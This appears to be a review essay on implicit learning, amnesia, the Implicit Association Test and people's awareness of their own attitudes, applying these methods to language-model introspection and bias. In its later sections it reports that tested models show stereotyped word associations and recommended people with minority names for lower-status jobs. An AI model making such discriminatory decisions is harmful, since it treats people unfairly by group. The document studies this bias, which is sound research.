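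Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, collected 181 such awareness tests from 73 articles. Of these, 78.5% found no significant awareness, but this is weaker support for implicit learning than it appears. If no participants had been aware of anything, only about 5% of the tests should have found significant awareness by chance, and 21.5% did. The average effect was small, about 0.31 standard deviations, so a study would need about 84 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual test. The median study had 16, which gives a chance of about 21%, almost exactly the proportion of tests that found significant awareness.

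A person can look unaware just by guessing badly on the test. Suppose the test contains 12 repeated layouts and 12 new ones, and that each of 100 people consciously recognises two of the repeated layouts and guesses on the other 22. They will average 13 out of 24, compared with 12 for pure guessing, but because guesses vary, about 42 of them will score 12 or less. A researcher who picks out these 42 as "unaware" will find that they search the familiar layouts as quickly as everyone else, because they know just as much and were only unlucky on the test.

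In practice people also differ in how much they learn, and Vadillo and colleagues simulated this too. They gave each of 1,000 imaginary participants a single memory strength $s$, averaging 1, and calculated both scores from it:

$$\text{time saved} = 100s + 30e_1 \qquad \text{awareness} = 0.3s + e_2$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are separate random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The error is small relative to the time saved and large relative to the awareness score, much as in real experiments, where the time saved is measured over hundreds of trials and awareness over a few dozen. The whole group saved about 100 milliseconds. Those who scored at or below chance on awareness still saved about 70, though the simulation contained no unconscious knowledge. This is regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score on a noisy test tend to be closer to average on any other measure. Shanks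 argued more broadly against this kind of selection in 2017.

Researchers still sort participants by their scores on awareness tests. *Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (2026) tested 16 people, nine of whom said they had noticed the pattern. On a forced-choice test with a 7.14% chance of guessing correctly, five scored above chance and eleven below. The learning effect remained without the five, and the paper concluded that it was mainly implicit. The published averages fit five people getting one answer in seven right and eleven getting none. If all 16 had been guessing, we would expect six or seven to score above chance, so the split was probably due to luck.

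The critics' case is not conclusive. When Vadillo and colleagues reanalysed 96 of the tests with a method that can provide evidence for the absence of an effect, most results favoured no awareness, though none strongly, and several strongly favoured awareness. Their data also cover only one task, and a weak average effect is compatible with some people having learned some things unconsciously. *Is Statistical Learning of a Salient Distractor’s Color Implicit, Inflexible and Distinct* (2022), which studies a related task, notes that awareness tests often consist of just one question, and that awareness did correlate with learning when Vadillo and colleagues used more sensitive tests.

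Part of the disagreement is about what should count as unaware. *Evidence of automatic processing in sequence learning using process-dissociation* (2012) describes Cheesman and Merikle's distinction between a subjective threshold, below which people feel they know nothing, and an objective one, below which they also show no knowledge when tested. Dienes accepts the subjective threshold, and many people who fall below it still sort strings well. The critics want evidence that more sensitive tests find nothing either. Paul Reber (2013) describes a way to avoid this argument by defining implicit and explicit memory by the brain systems responsible. That definition is precise, but it doesn't directly explain how the two operate differently. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* (2025) still calls verbal reports a "direct and exhaustive measure of awareness",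 an assumption that Shanks and St. John attacked.

### Putting the criteria to a language model

To meet the information criterion with a language model, researchers need to find out what the training taught before asking the model about it. Suppose they fine-tune a model to choose the riskier of two gambles, and the riskier one always has the larger prize. The model may have learned only to pick the larger prize, in which case it would be accurate if it denied being fond of risk. The researchers can check by offering it gambles in which the larger prize is also the safer choice. They can do this thousands of times without teaching it anything, because its weights are fixed. They should also ask a model trained on ingredient swaps about swaps as well as bans.

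Fixed weights also make the sensitivity criterion easier to meet. A person asked about a pattern will look for it afterwards, but a model in a fresh conversation has no record of the earlier question. Researchers can therefore ask hundreds of questions, some open and some multiple-choice, in different wordings and in formats close to the training examples. If a model can pick the right description of itself 60% of the time when guessing would give 50%, a test of 24 questions will detect this only about 19% of the time, and a test of 200 about 86%. The questions have to differ, because asking one question 200 times mostly measures how the model responds to that wording.

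Asking many questions creates the opposite risk. If an untrained model has a 5% chance of answering each question correctly by luck, it has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 50 independent questions right. Finding that a model can report something under some phrasing is therefore almost no evidence by itself. Researchers need to decide in advance how they will score the answers, and to ask the model the same questions before fine-tuning, just as grammar experiments need untrained groups. They should also repeat the fine-tuning on several copies, because one model is more like one participant than a sample of participants.

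Reber's objection to forced choice also applies to language models. A model trained to take risks might describe itself as bold rather than cautious because "bold" sounds like the riskier option. Its answer would then be another instance of the trained behaviour, not a report of it. Open questions avoid this problem but are less sensitive, a trade-off that grammar researchers also faced.

A model's confidence can provide additional evidence if researchers ask about it separately from the answer. The probability a model gives to the word "grammatical" isn't enough, because it is a finer measure of the judgment itself and doesn't show whether the model can report how reliable that judgment is. The guessing criterion is also risky, because a model trained to sound modest may say it is guessing regardless of what it knows. The zero-correlation criterion is less affected, since it depends on whether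 confidence rises and falls with accuracy. Even when it does, the model may only be picking up on which questions look hard. If a second model, shown only the questions, predicts the first model's mistakes as well as the first model's confidence does, that confidence is no evidence that the first model can tell when it knows. Bets are even less useful, because a model has nothing to lose, though it may still imitate human caution about losses.

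The distinction between judgment knowledge and structural knowledge is more useful. A model that correctly predicts which of two condos it would choose shows only that it can anticipate its own judgment. To show structural knowledge, it must say what the choice depends on. Plunkett and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o how much weight it gave each feature. A model could answer the first question well and the second badly, and a study that asked only one would miss this.

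Probes don't rely on the model's words, but what a probe finds may not be reportable, and a probe can score well without finding anything. If a model leaves butter out of 90% of its recipes, a probe that always predicts "no butter" will be right 90% of the time. So the probe must beat a prediction based on each ingredient's usual rate, as in the recipe experiment, and preferably also predictions based on the text of the prompt and on the same model before fine-tuning.

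Hieu Minh Nguyen's survey in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, reports that probes can read what characters in a story believe from a model's activations. It says that even Pythia-70m, a very small model, accurately represents beliefs from the standpoint of someone who knows everything that happened. A probe might manage that by picking up on the words of the story. The survey's better evidence is that using these probes to change the activations significantly changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs. This suggests that the models use the information, but not that they could report using it.

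## Skills that survive the loss of memory for facts and events

Healthy people may or may not use their memories of learning a pattern when they make choices, and studying people with amnesia makes it easier to find out. Amnesia here means being unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events after brain damage. If a person with amnesia still learns a skill, memories of the lessons can't explain it.

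### H.M. and the mirror

The best-known case is Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. during his lifetime. In 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. From then on he forgot events soon after they happened. *The Nature of Amnesia* describes his other abilities as normal, with an above-average IQ and no loss of language.

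The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Everyone is clumsy at first because the mirror makes some movements look reversed. H.M. made 30 attempts over three days, and his errors fell steadily, although each day he had no memory of having tried the task before. Gabrieli and colleagues later had him make seven attempts on each of three successive days and again after a week, 15 days and nearly a year. Macmillan's *Implicit memory without explicit memory* plots his results, which improved from session to session.

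H.M.'s case shows that practice can improve performance on a task that the learner doesn't remember practising, but it doesn't show that he could have performed the task without knowing any facts about it. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that the experimenter told him each time what to do, and that he used this knowledge while he traced.

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found the same pattern in a task that depends less on hand movements. Amnesic patients and controls read sets of three mirror-reversed words aloud on three days, and again about 13 weeks later. The patients got faster at the normal rate and kept the skill, but they were poor at recognising the words they had read. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia that usually follows years of heavy drinking and poor nutrition, can also learn physical skills. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation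 in Korsakoff's Syndrome* reviews an experiment in which nine of these patients learned to keep a stylus on a moving target as well as nine controls did.

Cohen and Squire took these findings to mean that the brain has more than one kind of long-term memory. Declarative memory holds facts and events, which people can usually describe. Procedural memory holds skills and habits, which show only in what people do. As Squire (2009) explains in *Memory and Brain Systems*, the two can form side by side. A child knocked down by a large dog may remember the event and also acquire a lasting fear of dogs, which she later takes to be part of her personality. On Squire's account, declarative memory depends on the hippocampus and the areas around it. Habits depend on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and some simple conditioned reflexes depend on the cerebellum.

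This is the separate-store explanation of why people can't describe some of what they have learned.

### Letter strings and weather forecasts

Anyone would struggle to describe how they trace a star, so tasks that call for a judgment are a better test of this explanation. In *Intact Artificial Grammar Learning in Amnesia* (1992), Knowlton, Ramus and Squire had 13 amnesic patients and 14 controls study letter strings from an artificial grammar and then sort new ones. The patients sorted them as well as the controls, but were worse at recognising the strings they had studied. They also sorted less well than the controls when the researchers told both groups to compare each new string with the old ones. Brooks's proposal that people judge a string by its resemblance to remembered strings therefore looks doubtful here, at least if it requires deliberate recall.

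Amnesic patients might score normally only because sorting needs less memory than recognition does. To rule this out, researchers needed patients with the opposite pattern, whom they found using a task in which people forecast the weather from cards.

The weather prediction task uses four cards with different patterns, and each trial shows one, two or three of them. The participant guesses rain or sunshine and then sees which it was. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes the original version, in which one card went with rain 75% of the time and another with sunshine 75% of the time. Each of the other two went with its outcome only 57% of the time. The same cards could be followed by rain on one trial and sunshine on the next, so remembering single trials would not help much.

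*Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (Knowlton, Squire and Gluck) found that amnesic patients and controls improved at the same rate, from 50% correct to about 65%. *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans* (Knowlton, Mangels and Squire, 1996) then also tested patients with Parkinson's disease, which deprives the striatum of dopamine.

| | Learned to forecast the weather | Remembered the training session |
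|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | yes | very poorly |
| Parkinson's disease | no | yes |

*Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems* (Squire and Zola, 1996) reports that patients with Parkinson's or Huntington's disease, both of which damage the striatum, never scored above 53% in any ten-trial block over the first 50 trials. Each group passed the task that the other failed, a pattern neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, so neither task can simply be the harder one. Knowlton and colleagues concluded that the two brain areas support separate learning systems that work in parallel, and that the striatum supports nonmotor tendencies as well as motor skills. Those tendencies would include at least some of what this field calls dispositions.

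The patients with amnesia matched the controls for only the first 50 trials, though. After that the controls did better, probably because they had begun to remember which cards went with what.

### Sequences and a sugar factory

In 1987 Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced a task that has become a standard test of implicit learning. An asterisk appears at one of four places on a screen, and people press the key below it as fast as they can. The researchers repeated a cycle of ten positions without telling the participants. People who saw the cycle sped up much more than people who saw random positions. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome also sped up, without noticing that anything repeated. But healthy people who had to count tones at the same time learned little or nothing of the sequence, so learning it without awareness still seems to take attention.

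As with letter strings, knowing the pairs would be enough for a clear gain in speed, so they need not have learned the whole cycle. No position follows itself, so blind guessing would predict the next one a third of the time. Someone who knew only which position most often follows each one would be right half the time, and someone who kept track of the last two positions would be right nine times in ten.

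Damage around the hippocampus impairs some learning that people can't report, which matters for the separate-stores account. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage* cites earlier studies in which such damage impaired both the implicit learning and the recognition of sequences where each item depends on the two before it. If those results are right, the hippocampus may be needed for complicated associations whether or not people can state them, and the division between brain systems doesn't match the division between what people can and cannot say.

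Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent took a different approach in 1984, with healthy people running a simulated sugar factory. Each month the participant chose how many workers to employ and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. The computer worked out the result from a rule that nobody told them:

$$P_t = 2W_t - P_{t-1} + e$$

Here $P_t$ is this month's output in thousands of tons, $W_t$ is the number of workers in hundreds, $P_{t-1}$ is last month's output, and $e$ is a random −1, 0 or 1. If the factory made 6,000 tons last month, 900 workers will make about 12,000 this month. Another month with 900 workers will then bring output back to about 6,000. The same number of workers can raise or lower output depending on the previous month's output, which makes the rule hard to spot.

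Practice made people better at hitting the target but no better at answering questions about how workers and output were related. Explaining the system to people improved their answers, but it improved their control only when they also had to talk through their decisions as they made them. So two kinds of knowledge seemed to develop separately in people with undamaged brains.

As with the letter strings, the questions may not have been about what people had learned. Someone could control the factory fairly well by remembering that employing 700 workers had given a good result the last time output was 6,000 tons, and she would have no general rule to report. In 1995 Zoltán Dienes and Richard Fahey found that people made their best decisions mainly in situations they had already handled successfully, which suggests that they were using a method like this.

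In 1989, William Stanley and colleagues asked people to explain to someone else how to run the system, a method that members of the same team also used with artificial grammars. With enough practice, people gave advice that helped others control the system, but their own performance improved well before their advice became useful. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can never put such knowledge into words. It fits the idea that knowledge has to become stronger, or change its form, before people can state it. But a skilled operator can also watch what she does and work out a rule from that, so she could give good advice even if she had no way to state the original knowledge.

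### Rules that turn into skills

Many skills start out as instructions. A child learning to tie her shoes makes a loop, wraps the other lace around it and pulls it through, perhaps saying each step aloud. As an adult she ties them in a few seconds, and when she teaches her own child, she may have to tie them slowly to find out what the steps are.

In the 1960s, Paul Fitts described three stages of learning a skill. In the first, the learner thinks about what to do and often talks herself through it. In the second, she links the steps and makes fewer mistakes, and in the third, she performs the skill with little attention. John Anderson's 1982 theory gave a mechanism for this. A beginner holds a fact in mind and uses general problem-solving methods to act on it. Practice builds the fact into a rule of the form "if this is the situation, do that", so that she no longer has to recall it. Practice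 also combines rules that she regularly uses in succession into one. Anderson called the whole process knowledge compilation, after the compilers that translate readable code into a form a computer runs directly.

Once practice has merged three steps into one, the skill no longer contains the middle step, so the learner can't report it by drawing on the skill alone. The original instruction may still be in declarative memory, or the learner may have forgotten it through disuse. On this theory, an expert who can't explain what she does might once have had the explanation, whereas Reber's participants never had an explanation of the rules behind his letter strings.

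In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared experienced golfers with novices. The experienced golfers wrote fuller descriptions of how to putt in general but remembered less about the particular putts they had just made, probably because they had not needed to pay attention to them. Their memories improved when they used an oddly shaped and weighted putter, which made them attend to what they were doing.

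### Whether one store would be enough

Critics of separate memory stores begin with the weather task, because people can do well on it with knowledge that anyone could state. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues gave 22 young adults a version in which sea animals predicted sun or snow. With the frequencies they set for each combination of animals, a participant who answered "snow" whenever one particular animal was present, and "sun" otherwise, would be right on 83 of the 93 trials that counted, or 89%, while ignoring the other three animals.

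Most participants used a slightly more elaborate strategy, relying mainly on the two most informative animals and considering the others only when those two didn't conflict. *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* summarises earlier studies by Gluck, Shohamy and Myers in which 80% to 90% of people began by learning what each card meant when it appeared alone, and guessed on the rest. People's descriptions of their strategy did not always match the one that best fitted their answers. Some of that mismatch could come from the fitting method, since several strategies lead to nearly the same answers.

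In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), David Lagnado and colleagues measured insight more directly. As people learned, they estimated what each card predicted and how much they had relied on it, and the researchers compared these estimates with each card's actual influence on people's forecasts. Both sets of estimates were accurate. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* reached a similar conclusion about children. These results count against using the task as a pure measure of implicit learning in healthy people. They cast less doubt on the amnesia findings, since healthy people can use declarative memory here and amnesic patients mostly can't. Repeatedly asking people about the cards may also have made them pay more attention to the cards.

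A more basic objection is that one weakened store can produce the pattern seen in amnesia. Suppose a healthy person retains 80% of the strings she studies and an amnesic patient retains 30%, and that both sort new strings by checking for familiar letter pairs. A pair that occurred in eight strings gives the patient eight chances to remember it:

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 0.94$$

She remembers most of the common pairs, so she sorts nearly as well as the healthy person, but she recognises far fewer whole strings. If the example is right, amnesia should slightly impair sorting too. But a comparison of 13 patients with 14 controls would detect a drop of half a standard deviation in sorting scores only about a quarter of the time.

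Published models work on a similar principle. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes one that stores every example in a single memory and uses it differently for each task. The model recognises an item by adding up its similarity to everything in memory, and categorises it by comparing its similarity to one category with its similarity to the others. A vague memory harms recognition more than categorisation. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* acknowledges that these models have more trouble explaining patients who categorise above chance but recognise nothing. One reply is that patients could learn the category during the test, because its members resemble one another and the other items don't. In 1999 Thomas Palmeri and Marci Flanery falsely told students that they had seen some dot patterns too briefly to notice. The students then picked out the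 members of the category at well above chance, although they had studied nothing.

Single-store theorists do not agree about what amnesia changes. In many models a learner adjusts an expectation $w$ after each outcome $o$ by

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(o - w)$$

and a small learning rate $\alpha$ averages over many trials, while a large one follows the latest few. David Shanks and colleagues fitted data from amnesic patients by giving them a lower rate than healthy people. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* tested the rate more directly and found that amnesic patients learned quickly, which implies a higher one. If amnesia can be modelled with a change in either direction, a good fit isn't much evidence for the theory.

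In *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (2005), Bayley, Frascino and Squire trained two patients with almost no declarative memory to choose the correct object from each of eight pairs. The patients learned over many weeks, yet at the start of each session they couldn't describe the task. When the researchers changed its format, the patients' performance collapsed. I find these two results harder to explain with a single memory store, because a weak version of ordinary memory should have carried over at least partly to the new format.

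Patients with Parkinson's disease can fail at forecasting while remembering the session. Weakening a general memory store would not cause this, so something else must be involved, though it need not be a second store. In 2004 Daphna Shohamy and colleagues found that such patients learned the weather task about normally when they watched the cards appear with the outcomes, but failed when they had to guess and learn from feedback. The striatum may therefore matter for how the brain acquires the knowledge rather than for where it stores it. Li, Fu and colleagues (2016), in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, found that the two methods also differ in healthy people. Cutting the training time from 7 seconds to 3 reduced accuracy for those who watched but not for those who guessed, though it reduced explicit knowledge in both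 groups.

### What separate stores would mean in a neural network

A transformer has no hippocampus or striatum, but it could have weights that affect what it does but not what it can say about itself. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to prefer risky bets. If the separate-stores account applied, disabling one set of weights should remove the preference without changing the model's ability to state facts it learned as statements. Disabling a different set should remove those facts and leave the preference. Even this result would not prove that the stores were separate, because in 1995 David Plaut produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words by damaging a neural network in different ways, although he had not given it a separate module for either.

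Training is a more practical way to test the separate-stores account. If that account is right, a few training sentences that state the preference should let the model report it at once, while thousands more risky choices would not. The preference should also be as rigid as the habits of Bayley's patients, and might disappear when the researchers describe the bets in prose instead of numbers.

A complete separation is hard to maintain for at least one model, because GPT-4o could describe its preferences fairly well after Plunkett and colleagues had trained it only on choices. The recipe model could still have had a habit that its answers couldn't draw on. But anyone who attributes that failure to separate stores would have to explain why the model couldn't describe a habit learned from recipes when GPT-4o could describe preferences learned from choices between condos.

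## Attitudes measured without asking, in people and in language models

Plunkett and colleagues could check GPT-4o's account of its preferences against thousands of its choices. Psychologists who ask people how they feel about social groups rarely have such a record, and people have reasons not to answer candidly. Since the 1990s, psychologists have therefore tried to measure attitudes without asking about them, mostly by timing how quickly people sort words and pictures. The attitudes inferred from these timings often differ from the ones people report, and researchers have argued ever since about how to interpret the difference.

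### The Implicit Association Test

Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, in 1998. It relies on people being faster to press the same key for two kinds of thing if they already associate them. In a version about age, a person sorts one item at a time by pressing "e" or "i", usually in seven rounds:

1. She sorts photographs of faces into young and old.
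2. She sorts words such as "joyful" and "awful" into pleasant and unpleasant.
3. Faces and words now alternate. Young faces and pleasant words share one key, and old faces and unpleasant words share the other.
4. She does the same again for longer.
5. She sorts only faces, with the keys for young and old swapped.
6. Faces and words alternate again, but old faces now share a key with pleasant words.
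7. She does this again for longer.

Half the participants do the two pairings in the opposite order, because whichever comes first tends to be easier. The score, D, compares the average times for the two pairings:

$$D = \frac{M_{\text{old + pleasant}} - M_{\text{young + pleasant}}}{SD_{\text{all trials}}}$$

These reaction times are invented, and there are far fewer of them than in a real test:

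| Pairing | Invented times (milliseconds) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Young with pleasant | 560, 900, 640, 700 | 700 |
| Old with pleasant | 620, 980, 680, 840 | 780 |

Dividing the 80-millisecond difference by the standard deviation of all eight times, about 149 milliseconds, gives a D of 0.54. By the usual convention this is a moderate preference for the young, and a D above 0.65 would be a strong one. Dividing by the standard deviation stops people from scoring high just because they are slow. Someone who took twice as long over every item would have a difference of 160 milliseconds but the same D. The full scoring method also discards extremely slow answers, penalises mistakes, and averages one D from the short rounds with another from the long ones.

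If the 980 in the table had been 660, D would have been zero. A real test has about 120 trials that count, so a single slow answer matters much less, but scores still change a good deal between sittings. Greenwald and Calvin Lai averaged the available studies in 2020 and found a correlation of 0.50 between people's first and second scores. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average should therefore expect to score about half a standard deviation above it next time.

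The test's correlation with behaviour is weaker still. Greenwald and colleagues put it at 0.27 in a 2009 meta-analysis, and at 0.24 for behaviour towards Black and white people. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and colleagues, using a different selection of results, got about 0.15 for race, so the scores account for roughly 2% of the differences in how people behaved. A 2019 meta-analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues covered 217 reports and some 36,000 participants. With both kinds of measure in the same statistical model, implicit measures had a coefficient of 0.14 and questionnaires 0.11. An IAT score is therefore a poor guide to what a particular person will do, though questionnaires did no better. Gawronski (2019) warns that the scores don't measure bias alone, but he doesn't think this makes implicit bias irrelevant to discrimination.

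### Whether people know their own scores

In 1995 Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji defined implicit attitudes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience". On a strict reading, people don't recognise which past experiences influence them, but they can still know that they feel uneasy around old people. Many psychologists nevertheless concluded that the attitudes themselves were hidden from the people who hold them. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?*, a later study that adapts the IAT to a new subject, still quotes the definition and treats implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to them.

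The usual evidence that people are unaware of their implicit attitudes was that test scores and questionnaire answers often correlate weakly. Adam Hahn and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that this correlation doesn't measure awareness. They described five Implicit Association Tests, each comparing two social groups, and asked people to predict their results before taking them. Across four studies, people predicted the pattern of their own scores well, and the correlation between a person's predictions and results was typically above 0.5. Their accuracy didn't depend on whether the researchers described the scores as true attitudes or as associations picked up from the culture.

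People can accurately predict the pattern of their implicit attitude scores while misjudging how high the scores are. For example, if someone predicts scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the predictions correlate perfectly with the scores but are each 0.3 too low. Goedderz (2023) reports that people who predicted their patterns accurately also systematically underestimated their scores, and that people are often surprised by their results.

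A more serious difficulty is that a person could predict her pattern of scores without consulting her own attitudes. If nearly everyone in a country shows a stronger preference on one of the five tests than on another, anyone who knows this will predict her own scores fairly well. In their fourth study, Hahn and colleagues found that people's predictions contained information about themselves beyond what they knew about typical results. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, pooled 17 replications and found accurate predictions in all of them. Hahn had run or closely supervised all 17, so they are not independent checks.

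People can also predict their scores on less culturally charged subjects. In *Awareness and Calibration*, about a hundred people predicted their IAT scores for baked goods, and the average within-person correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.41. The median was higher, at 0.59, because a minority who predicted very badly pulled the average down.

The philosopher Jules Holroyd argues that people become aware of their implicit attitudes only by inferring them from their own behaviour, much as they would infer someone else's. *A Patchier Picture Still* objects that Hahn's participants predicted their scores before taking the tests, so they couldn't yet have observed how they behaved on them. This isn't a strong objection, since someone who has noticed herself crossing the road to avoid certain strangers could predict her score from that.

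In *Awareness of implicit attitudes* (2023), Morris and Kurdi tried to separate inner access from inference in eight studies with about 8,000 participants. People predicted their implicit attitude scores for many targets, including ones that would be hard to guess, and their predictions were much more accurate than those of outsiders who knew only their demographic details. This is evidence that they drew on more than knowledge of their culture. But accuracy varied widely between people and between targets, and predictions followed explicit attitudes much more closely than implicit ones. A study that closely copied Hahn's procedure, but ran online with a more diverse group of adults, found a considerably smaller effect than the original. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* attributes part of the drop in online samples to people predicting scores closer to their explicit ratings, and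 still concludes that the attitudes are largely open to awareness.

Researchers can stop people from using what they know about a group by giving them an attitude towards something new. *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes* did this with 4,448 people and concluded that successful predictions probably come from inference. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* reported eight experiments with 6,794 people. Its learning procedures pushed people's implicit and explicit evaluations of the same target in opposite directions, so a prediction could match only one of them.

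The predictions moved in the same direction as the explicit evaluations. The procedures had a standardised effect of 0.59 on explicit evaluations, 0.22 on implicit ones, and 0.37 on predictions. Predictions and implicit scores were related at 0.35 among people whose two evaluations agreed, but at only 0.06, close to zero, among those whose evaluations conflicted.

This is the best evidence against inner access, because it removes the other sources that could make a prediction accurate. It may not apply to attitudes that people have had for decades. An attitude acquired half an hour earlier in a laboratory has had no chance to show up in someone's life, and the implicit effect was small enough that there may have been little to notice. But people who know their long-standing attitudes from how those attitudes have shown up in their lives know them in Holroyd's way.

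### Three explanations of the gap

If the woman who scored 0.54 writes on a questionnaire that she likes old and young people equally, she may be unaware of her preference, or she may know about it and be unwilling to say so. Or she may notice that she warms more quickly to young faces, think this unfair, and give the answer she endorses on reflection. In that case, the questionnaire records her opinion correctly.

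Her prediction helps to distinguish these possibilities. If she is unaware of the preference, she should predict a score near zero. If she predicts a preference for the young and still ticks "equally", she is either hiding the preference or disagreeing with her own reaction. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* sets the stricter condition that predictions must explain IAT scores better than ordinary ratings do, since people might otherwise just be repeating their ratings. Goedderz and colleagues found that people's predictions met this condition and fully accounted for the relation between IAT scores and ratings. This pattern is consistent with people feeling a preference they don't endorse.

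To tell whether people are unwilling to report an attitude or answer differently after reflection, researchers need to vary how embarrassing it is to be honest. It is easier to admit to an association absorbed from the culture than to a true attitude, so embarrassed people should have predicted their scores more honestly when the test was described as measuring cultural associations. Hahn's participants were equally accurate under both descriptions, which is mild evidence against embarrassment, though it applies to their predictions and not to their questionnaire answers.

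Embarrassment is also unlikely to explain some gaps between what people report and how they respond on implicit tests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes work by Hauser and Schwarz on words like "cause" and "restore". People rate both as neutral, but "cause" tends to appear near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near words like "peace" and "health". On implicit tests, people respond to "cause" as something negative. They have no reason to be embarrassed about disliking the word, so the rating probably reflects what it means, while the test reflects the words it tends to appear near.

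Apsel and Jones favour a similar account of social bias, in which people learn associations between things that tend to occur together around them, much as they learn which letters follow which in an artificial grammar. An IAT score could then reflect the patterns a person has been exposed to rather than an attitude she holds in the ordinary sense. Programs that learn from ordinary text, and represent each word only by the words that appear near it, show associations resembling people's IAT results. Language models also learn from ordinary text.

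### Word associations in language models

Developers train chatbots to avoid stereotypes, and the training works when someone asks them directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave GPT-4 questions that couldn't be answered from the information provided, such as which of two people hadn't worked hard enough. GPT-4 chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. On 70 yes-or-no decisions, it treated social groups almost identically.

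They then adapted the IAT. Models have no meaningful reaction times, so each prompt listed words in random order and asked the model to write one of two names or labels after each. A list might mix "wedding" and "parents" with "management" and "office", with Julia and Ben as the names. If $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two labels, $X_a$ and $X_b$ the sets of words that the stereotype links to each, and $N$ the number of times a label went with a set, then

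$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(s_a,X_a)}{N(s_a,X_a)+N(s_a,X_b)} + \frac{N(s_b,X_b)}{N(s_b,X_a)+N(s_b,X_b)} - 1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no lean either way. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" to seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another, it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1.

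Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 3, on 21 stereotypes with over 33,000 prompts. They found biases on 19 of the 21, strongest for race. The exceptions were Asian and Hispanic names. On sexual orientation, the models leaned in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to show more bias.

In a matching set of prompts, the models had to make decisions. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to assign Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for lower-status jobs. These decision biases were weaker than the word associations, and the models refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word lists.

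To test whether GPT-4's word associations were connected to its decisions, Bai and colleagues had it do both tasks in a single prompt. Each one-point rise in the word score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the model would discriminate about 73% of the time at a score of 1. But GPT-4 could see its word list when it made the decision, so after writing "Ben" next to "management", it may have just stayed consistent with that answer. The result is therefore poor evidence that one disposition in its weights produces both the associations and the decisions.

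The tests given to models are less like the tests given to people than their names suggest, as Bai and colleagues caution. Someone taking the IAT tries to be quick in both pairings, and the association shows because one pairing slows her down. The models had no such conflict, and a model that treated the prompt as a puzzle about which words usually go together would score 1 by solving it.

The direct questions and the decisions also measured different things. GPT-4 disagrees that women are bad at managing people, which is consistent with giving Ben the management workshop, because the task requires it to choose someone. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, the bias shrank. GPT-4 answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science, and 100% of the time for the humanities. Some of the gap between its opinions and its decisions therefore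 comes from comparing answers to different questions, the mistake that Shanks and St. John's information criterion is meant to prevent.

Apsel and Jones repeated the word test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes and running each 50 times. They tested the models with and without reasoning, which is text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it.

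| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning did not significantly change any model's associations with words like "cause" and "restore". If it simply weakened learned associations, it should have weakened these too. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from the models' training, which covers racism but not the connotations of the word "cause". They did not examine what the models wrote while reasoning, so this is a guess.

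In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the bias that remains. They report that models trained to avoid stereotypes often fail to represent race internally, and argue that this training increases implicit bias. On this account, a model can write "black" after "awful" because it doesn't represent the word as being about race, so it doesn't apply whatever it learned in training about racism. The model would be unaware, in a sense, of the prompt's subject rather than of its own dispositions.

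### Whether self-descriptions are about the model that gives them

Hahn's critics asked whether people who predict their own scores know themselves or only know what people are like. *Strangers to Themselves* examines the same question in language models, with stricter controls than most human studies. It uses nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 model entries from six developers. Three of the entries are frontier models run both with and without reasoning. For each test, it measures how often a model behaves in a certain way under various conditions, then checks how well different predictions track those rates.

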